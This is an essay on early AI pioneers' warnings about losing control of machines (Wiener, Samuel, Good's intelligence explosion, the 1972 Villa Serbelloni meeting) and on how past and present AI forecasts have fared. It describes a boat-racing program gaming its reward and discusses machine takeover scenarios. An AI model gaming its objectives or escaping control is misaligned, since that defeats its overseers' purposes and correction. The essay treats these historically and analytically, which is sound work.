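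Wiener's evidence about existing machines was weaker. He described checkers programs that reviewed past games, adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as the number of pieces, and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that they had escaped the programmer's "completely effective control". This is true only in the sense that the programmer couldn't predict their moves, since he could still turn the machine off at any time.

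Wiener also argued that no slave could be both perfectly intelligent and perfectly obedient, because clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. But those slaves were people who had interests of their own before anyone enslaved them. The comparison works only if an intelligent machine would also have interests of its own, which his main critic denied.

### Samuel's reply

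That critic was Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was the best-known example of the machines that worried Wiener. He replied in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the main points. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. It can't do anything until someone has told it how to proceed, he argued, and apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

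Many of the pioneers would readily have accepted the second alternative, or something close to it, since their argument for machine intelligence assumed that the brain is a machine. The rest of Samuel's reply is stronger. It refutes the idea of a machine that suddenly decides to rebel, and it counts against Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves.

Samuel's objection is much weaker against the bottle factory example, which doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The owner's instruction causes the trouble because the machine carries it out. The danger lies in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions". A machine told to produce as many bottles as possible may derive, by rules its programmer wrote, the intention to keep the production line running all night, even though nobody wanted it to. Wiener had also answered the slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that wasn't put into it.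 In the opening paragraphs of his article, he complained that people took it to mean they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, which doesn't follow.

Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he sent a colleague comments on a much earlier paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of having developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Wiener had died by then, and Samuel thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. He preferred what Wiener had written in 1952, that the dangers of the machine came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will.

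Anyone who cites Wiener should therefore say which year they mean. But Wiener's two positions are closer than Samuel thought. The danger in the bottle factory comes from our own shortcomings, because the machine does exactly what a stupid instruction tells it to do. By 1960 Wiener had added that the machine might act too fast for us to correct the mistake.

Samuel and Wiener also had opposite reasons to exaggerate. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, while Wiener felt a duty to publicise the dangers. This is one more reason to judge the dispute by the arguments and by what machines have done since.

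### What machines have done since

Present systems support Samuel on one point and contradict him on another. GPT-4.5 posed as a person in San Diego because Jones and Bergen told it to, so the intention came from people, as Samuel said it must. But nobody told it how to proceed. No programmer wrote rules for sounding like a shy young person who uses slang, and the developers could not have explained in detail how the network did it. Samuel could reply that the training method was itself an instruction. Hartree could have saved Lovelace's dictum in the same way, but neither defence would help anyone predict what the machine would do.

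A video game gives a simple example of Wiener's "colorful imitation". In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the points it scored by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average. Samuel could fairly say that the program had no will and did exactly what its makers rewarded, while Wiener could say that they had rewarded the wrong thing. The case shows how easily people misstate a purpose, but it doesn't show them losing control, because the program was harmless and its makers could watch it and stop it.

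The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is a test of Wiener's point about speed. A person reading its 17 million lines at one line a second, without sleeping, would need 197 days. Lean checks each step automatically, so two groups were able to confirm the proof the day after its release. People can therefore keep up with a machine that is far too fast for them if they have another machine they trust to check its work. Wiener didn't discuss this remedy. It works well for proofs because logic has exact rules for what counts as a valid step, but nobody has an equally exact rule for deciding whether a machine is pursuing the purpose we really desire.

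### Good's intelligence explosion

An early version of Good's argument appears in an IBM research report of June 1959. Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one and so set off an "explosion". He wrote that handing science and technology over to such machines might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also thought the world might go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many, so he favoured working on AI with ordinary computers straight away, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

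The well-known version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".
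5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute, because the third follows from the definition. The fourth needs support. Good said there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but whether one happens depends on how much each machine can improve on the last.

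Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 120. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the scores go to 130, then 135, and approach 140 without ever reaching it. If instead each machine is 20 per cent better than its predecessor, the tenth successor scores about 619 and the scores grow without limit. Both series are consistent with Good's first three steps. The time each generation takes also matters, since even a brilliant designer may have to wait for a factory to make new chips.

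The best recent writers who start from Good's paragraph treat it as a problem to work on. Yudkowsky asks how fast intelligence would grow if machines kept using it to make themselves more intelligent, and calls the question open. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and then analyses it.

Good did answer some objections. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that building a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless, because the usual method of making people is easier. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent, but this is a guess about costs. In 1962 he had also considered that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

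Good also answered Samuel's point about the will. He wrote that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, whatever they may feel. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make the same reply with chess programs, which pursue a goal very effectively without being conscious. This seems right, since a missile is just as dangerous whether or not it wants to hit you.

None of this makes the explosion dangerous in itself. Good's argument, if it works, shows that machines could improve very quickly, but he mentioned control only in his last few words, about the machine being docile enough. A warning also needs a reason to expect that people would fail to give the machines the right aim. Wiener supplied such a reason, but writers who rely on Good alone lack one.

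### Did Good change his mind?

Good opened his 1965 paper by arguing for building the machine quickly: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." People who quote him as a warning usually leave this sentence out, which makes him sound more worried than he was. The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that they often also omit his condition that the machine be docile. That omission makes Good sound less worried than he was.

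Barrat also reports that Good later lost his optimism. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his famous sentence should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

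Barrat's report that Good changed his mind is probably true. He quotes the biography at length, and Pendleton had told him about the change of mind before she found the biography. It also quotes a remark about man building the machine "in his own image", which does appear in the 1965 paper. But Barrat is the only source. He was writing a book about how AI might end the human era, and he was delighted to find that Good agreed with him. He also makes some mistakes elsewhere, such as placing Frank Rosenblatt at MIT when Rosenblatt's reports came from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. In 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, reissued the opening of the paper with the hopeful sentence unchanged, but a reprint is weak evidence of what he believed by then.

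Good changed his mind mainly about politics. In 1962 he imagined that an American machine and a Russian one would meet at a summit and decide to join together, which he called "a possible route to world government". He wanted the United Nations to control the result. By 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to defeat any attempt at control. He may well have been right the second time, but he said he only suspected it, and as a statistician he had no special knowledge of international relations.

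### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

In 1972 a group of AI researchers had a good opportunity to act on such warnings. Donald Michie persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to host a meeting at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, from 11 to 15 June. The ten participants included McCarthy, and Michie gave them Good's 1965 paper to read. Only Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came from outside computing. The director of the villa said afterwards that the group had badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

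Powell found an unpublished outline of the discussion in the archives. The participants worried that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control because people couldn't understand complex systems. They also feared that machine intelligence would help "political megalomaniacs", give governments new ways to detect and coerce their citizens, and lead to "international cut-throat competition". As remedies, they suggested research on programs that could understand other programs and state monitoring of access to large databases.

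They then did very little about it. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and the group signed a statement saying that important social consequences were coming but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that it was too early. She argues that the researchers had been speculating all week and were protecting their funding. In April 1971, Michie had planned the meeting entirely around threats. By the time it took place, James Lighthill had been reviewing British AI research for the government, and Michie knew that his laboratory was likely to lose funding. The meeting's terms of reference now also included benefits, and the outline gives threats and benefits roughly equal space.

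The timing is suggestive, but Powell doesn't quote any participant admitting to this motive. The claim that it was "too early to speculate" was plainly untrue, since the participants had just filled in a questionnaire about the next fifty years. "Too early to act" is a different claim, and McCarthy seems to have believed it. He had written to Michie in April that policy could wait until researchers knew more. In the speech he planned for the meeting, he added that AI itself would help people understand the consequences of different policies. The charge fits Michie least well. That November he recommended procedures for auditing computer programs. He later asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried three times to arrange another conference, with little support from his colleagues.

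It is also unclear what the group could usefully have done. As Powell points out, the machines that later raised these problems were neural networks, which the researchers at Villa Serbelloni were not building. Safeguards designed for the programs of 1972 might have been useless. But the group could have started on auditing and rules about government surveillance, which don't depend much on how a machine works.

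### How people use the warnings today

The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes both Turing and Wiener in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and treats Wiener's sentence about purposes as a statement of the problem he is trying to solve. Muehlhauser (2012) lists Turing's 1951 remark and Good's 1959 report in a history of ideas about the risks of AI. Others use the same names to suggest a consensus. Minsky, whom a writer could easily add to these names, wrote in 1966 that a "rapid evolutionary process" would begin once programs could really improve themselves. That is a claim about speed and, like Good's first four steps, is not by itself a warning.

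The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he writes that the pioneers of AI mostly did not consider that their work might be risky. He treats Good as an exception who, in a passage that Bookmate reproduces, "might have been the first" to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's claim is too strong for 1972, when the researchers at Villa Serbelloni listed the risks in some detail and nearly half of those who answered Michie's question about a takeover thought the danger was at least substantial. His claim is much more accurate about what the pioneers did, since most of them went back to work after the meeting.

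The warnings are good evidence against the common claim that today's AI companies invented the fear of losing control to attract attention, or that people got it from recent films. In 1964, Burck told the readers of *Fortune* that the idea had haunted people since the beginning of history, and he mentioned Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice.

The fear that machines will take over is poor evidence of a real danger, because people had it long before any machine could pose one. Suppose there was a 95 per cent chance that some prominent scientist would have warned of a takeover by 1960 if the danger is real, and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.06. The warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good weren't independent either. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war. The LessWrong post *Norbert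 Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes a strong overlap between Wiener's article and the site's own discussions of AI risk. That overlap would be stronger evidence if the people in those discussions had never come across Wiener's ideas, even second-hand.

The pioneers' arguments are better evidence than their reputations. Wiener's argument can be checked against real machines, and his point that people easily misstate a purpose has held up well. The fourth step of Good's argument is still unproved, and his authority can't substitute for proof, since anyone can read his reasoning and judge it. Samuel's authority can't reassure us either. In 1960 he knew more about learning machines than almost anyone, but he was wrong to say that someone would always have to tell them how to proceed.

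## Do their missed dates count against present forecasts?

People who distrust present forecasts of AI cite the pioneers' record as evidence against those forecasts. They say experts have promised human-level AI for seventy years and the predicted dates have kept passing without it, so today's promises deserve little trust. This argument has a better starting point than proof by consensus, because it judges forecasters by their track record, as Goldman advised novices to do. But Simon and Minsky made the missed forecasts and other people are making the present ones, so the argument also needs a reason to think that both groups go wrong in the same way.

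### Springs and winters

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives such a reason in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes a cycle in which researchers achieve something striking, predict rapid progress and attract a lot of money. Then progress stalls, and the money and jobs disappear in what the field calls an AI winter. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of one in 1984, and it began about five years later. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

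Her list of early optimists includes Shannon, even though he sounded careful in the 1961 panel discussion. That same year he also said he confidently expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. Nothing of the kind had appeared by 1976, so his record as a forecaster is more mixed than his best remarks suggest.

Mitchell attributes the failures to four mistakes. The first is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The second is to assume that what people find easy will be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. The third is to describe programs in words that assume what needs proving. McDermott suggested that a programmer who had named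 part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed it understood. The fourth is to suppose that intelligence is all in the brain and has little to do with the body or emotions.

The pioneers certainly made the first mistake. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected the essence of great chess playing to reveal the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess, could do almost nothing else.

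It is less clear that researchers were still making this mistake in 2021. Mitchell began her paper with self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions, which had all proved much harder to build than many people expected. Five years later, conversational companions are commonplace and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but nobody sells a robot that can keep house. Predicting the next word also looked like a narrow task, yet networks trained on it now write software and prove theorems, so that first step did lead to broader abilities. Mitchell's second point has held up much better. She listed hard mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines, and machines have mastered a good deal of it while still being unable to master laundry.

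### A critic who keeps score

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and founder of several robot companies, has criticized bad predictions for years. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he wrote of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. His main point, reproduced in Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, was that new inventions in AI and robotics take far longer to come into wide use than people imagine. In an interview, Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the example of a news story announcing that driverless cars were already in Tokyo. The story was about one taxi that made four round trips a day on the same route, with a person in the driver's seat.

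Unlike most critics, Brooks made dated predictions of his own. He published them on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic". He admits that he did not foresee language models. But he had predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he generously counts language models as that thing, even though they are deep learning systems.

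In his latest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks grades seven more predictions early. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also sees no chance that before 2028 a robot will physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed.

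Both predictions look safe, but Brooks worded them as "no earlier than", so they are correct whether the event happens on the date, thirty years later or never. He deserves credit for making them when many people in the industry were promising the opposite, and for setting some deadlines that he may miss.

His predictions are also mostly about machines in the physical world and how fast people adopt them. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, that even software typically needs another twenty to spread, and that reshaping the economy takes more than fifty. He thinks forecasters go wrong when they jump from one of these scales to another. This is a good reason to doubt that a new model will transform every office within two years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the model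 can do the work. The pioneers' best-known dates were about what machines would be able to do.

A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles might be getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that the only reason to assume it was the wish to be special. But someone who always denies that this time is different will usually be right and still miss the one occasion when it matters. Someone who said every year from 1957 to 1996 that no computer would beat the world chess champion the following year would have been right 39 times and wrong the last time. To judge whether this time is different, we have to look at the present evidence as well as the past failures.

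### What a missed date refutes

A reader in 1960 who has been listening to Simon might give a 60 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive by 1980, 30 per cent that it will arrive later and 10 per cent that it never will. In 1981 she has to drop the first possibility and rescale the other two to add up to 100 per cent, so "later" rises to 75 per cent (30/40) and "never" to 25 per cent (10/40). The missed date refutes "by 1980", but she should still think that human-level AI will probably arrive.

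The failure does count a little against the possibility claim, which has fallen from 90 per cent to 75. A longer delay counts for more. Suppose two thirds of her "later" fell between 1981 and 2026:

| When human-level AI arrives | Her view in 1960 | After 1980 has passed | After 2026 has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1981 to 2026 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| After 2026 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
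| Never | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The last column would be right only if the missed dates were her only evidence. She has also seen machines learn to converse, write programs and prove theorems. If that much progress is ten times as likely when human-level AI is on its way as when it will never come, Bayes' rule takes her from even odds to 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. The figure of ten is only a guess, but a reader who counts the missed dates as evidence has to count the progress too.

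Even someone who ignores the progress can't conclude that the wait will go on indefinitely. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for events that have never yet happened, starts with no opinion about how likely the event is in any given year. After n years without it,

chance of m more years without it = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop without human-level AI. The chance of ten more is therefore 71/81, or 88 per cent, which leaves about one chance in eight that it arrives within a decade. This record is a good reason to reject claims that human-level AI is nearly certain to arrive in that time, but not to rule it out.

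How much to trust Simon after his miss is a separate calculation. Suppose that a careful forecaster misses 40 per cent of his confident dates and a careless one misses 90 per cent, and that our reader initially thought Simon equally likely to be either. After one miss, the odds that he is careful are 40 to 90, or a probability of 31 per cent. After a second, unrelated miss, the probability would be 16 per cent.

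None of this lowers her trust in another forecaster unless he resembles Simon. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 predicts human-level AI within five years. She might give this a 50 per cent chance if his method is sound, and 5 per cent if he shares the pioneers' faults. If she is 80 per cent sure that he shares them, she should give his forecast 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50, or 14 per cent. If she is only 20 per cent sure, she should give it 41 per cent. So the argument from past failure depends mostly on how similar the two generations are.

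### Was it always twenty years away?

Muehlhauser checked the history and found that, contrary to a popular argument, experts have not said in every decade that human-level AI was twenty years away. If they had, we could expect the present generation to be doing the same. He dates the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973, and some of it looks worse in retelling than it was, as with Simon's forecast about work and the *Life* article on Minsky.

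After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that older researchers gradually realised in the 1970s that their schedule had been far too optimistic, and that some later warned younger colleagues against claiming too much. Of the three forecasts in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection that date from 1971 to 1992, two were by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men worked out when computers would match their estimates of the brain's computing power. Muehlhauser knows of no survey of experts on the question between Michie's and one in 2005. Some researchers may have stayed optimistic in private, but hopes they never published can't be counted as missed forecasts.

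The boom of the early 1980s differed from what came before because it was mainly about expert systems, some of which worked. R1 helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and most of its customers did not expect a machine that could think like a person.

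There were exceptions. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by asking whether AI was close to a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but went on to describe how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It quoted the AI researcher Patrick Winston, who worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment. AI researchers also introduced the phrase "AI winter", at the 1984 panel where McDermott gave his warning. He wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public before it was too late.

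Mitchell sees more ambition in the period than Muehlhauser does. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to put advanced AI at the core of a new kind of computer, and the American government's Strategic Computing Initiative funded work towards general AI. Both accounts can be right, because Mitchell describes what governments hoped their funding would produce and Muehlhauser describes what researchers predicted.

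"Always twenty years away" therefore fits some founders before 1973 but is a poor description of expert opinion since then. Over a third of the forecasts that Armstrong and colleagues studied fall 15 to 25 years ahead, but that collection leans heavily towards futurists and people whom Kruel interviewed. Mitchell cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the median answer gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2060, more than twenty years ahead in each case.

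Mitchell's examples of optimism include a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". If that means 2025, he has missed on a strict definition of human-level AI. But 18 years have passed since he made this 17-year forecast, so his ratio of actual to predicted wait is still only about 1.1, while the ratio for Simon's 1960 forecast is 3.3 and rising. One good forecast may be luck, and people remember this one partly because Legg became famous, but it shows that a forecaster can be optimistic without being wrong by decades.

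### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made many short-range predictions about AI in the past few years, so we can check whether they err in the same direction as the pioneers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Javier Prieto analysed these in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). He mentions an earlier analysis of 64 questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

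A later survey is more revealing because one would expect its respondents to be overoptimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, most of whom the AI Digest website had recruited through its newsletter and social media. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Around the start of 2025, the respondents predicted AI's best scores on several tests by the end of the year and how much three leading AI companies would be earning.

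| What they predicted | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
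| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They were very close on two of the six, too high on one and too low on three. Two of the forecasts were less bold than the starting values suggest, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24 per cent and on SWE-bench to about 72 per cent while the survey was still new. Their worst overestimate was that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6 per cent did.

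This group did not overestimate technical progress as the pioneers had. But accuracy in predicting next year's test scores doesn't show whose date for human-level AI is better, since those in the survey who expected it by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

Other groups have predicted dates that were much too late. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reports that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. Progress in mathematics surprised them more. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, roughly thirty years away. Claude, guided by Alpöge, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, less than two years after the survey. Simon and Newell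 had erred in the opposite direction, allowing ten years for an important new theorem that took 69.

The survey in Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd has a stake in this result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, by 2030. But he is open about his own misses, such as giving AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

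Todd calls the leaders' optimism slight, because what they promised within six months usually happened in six to 18. That error is small in months, but the actual wait was one to three times the predicted one, which is not obviously better than the pioneers managed. At the same ratio, human-level AI promised in three years would take three to nine years.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives famous forecasters worse marks. By September it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also marks each one only as a hit or a miss, without recording how late it was.

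Whether experts predict milestones too early or too late seems to depend partly on the task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates AI researchers predicted for various milestones with what happened. They expected a machine to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but one did so in 2021. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about the middle of 2021, but none had. So Brooks can be right that people expect too much of robots, and Todd can be right that they expected too little of language models. Adding thirty years to every forecast because the pioneers' dates were too early would have made the recent predictions about mathematics even less accurate.

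### The forecasts of 2026

Opinions about human-level AI still vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel gave in April and May. To meet its demanding milestone, an AI system on sale to the public must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when most of them would agree that such a system existed. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

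These dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the chance given arrival this century is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts put that conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, which places the even-odds date in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two different questions, but newspaper readers who see "2050" may well think the panel is more confident than it is.

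Legg is far more optimistic than the panel, but his milestone is weaker. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent. The different definitions explain some of the gap between his date and the panel's. But anyone who accepted both dates would have to expect about twenty years between a minimal AGI and one that outperforms the best professionals. McCarthy, by contrast, thought in 1972 that a machine equal to a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers.

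Individual forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he said two to three (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus compared a cautious statement Hassabis made in January with a bolder one from a few months later, and sided with the first. Marcus expects no AGI this decade. He shares the definition Hassabis gave in January, which requires all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics as Einstein did.

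*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Good, by contrast, kept moving his date later as the years passed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's changes may be a sensible response to news, but someone whose date moves by several years within one year can't know it to within two or three years.

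### What has changed since the pioneers

Present forecasters can test existing machines on tasks, whereas the pioneers had to imagine the machines whose arrival they were predicting. The research organisation METR, for example, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert needs for them. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

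Feedback this fast lets people correct themselves. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too slow because he placed them halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He fixed this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Simon had to wait ten years to learn that he was wrong about chess. Present forecasters also state probabilities much more often than the early pioneers did, so when something they called unlikely doesn't happen, it doesn't look like a failed prediction.

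But this feedback covers only the intermediate steps. No forecast of human-level AI has yet come true, and human-level AI may depend on abilities that the tests don't measure. Hassabis himself lists continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved. In this respect, a forecaster in 2026 is in much the same position as Simon was, though probably much closer to the goal.

Forecasters are also still self-selected. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes people he knew who staked their careers on AI becoming hugely important, including one who went on to co-found Anthropic. Matthews thought this was a bad bet at the time and now says it worked out. Their success is some evidence of good judgement, but it also means AI companies are full of people who expected rapid progress before they joined, as Grace suspected of the early field. Similarly,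 respondents to the AI Digest survey had chosen to follow a newsletter about AI.

The commercial interest is much larger than it was in the 1960s, when the founders mostly needed grants. Company leaders now have investors to persuade, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than a panel of outside experts did. They can have other motives too, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously. But company leaders also see new models before anyone else, so better information could explain their earlier dates as well as bias could. Over Todd's 18 months, their forecasts were too early but still closer to the truth than those of the superforecasters, who had less commercial interest.
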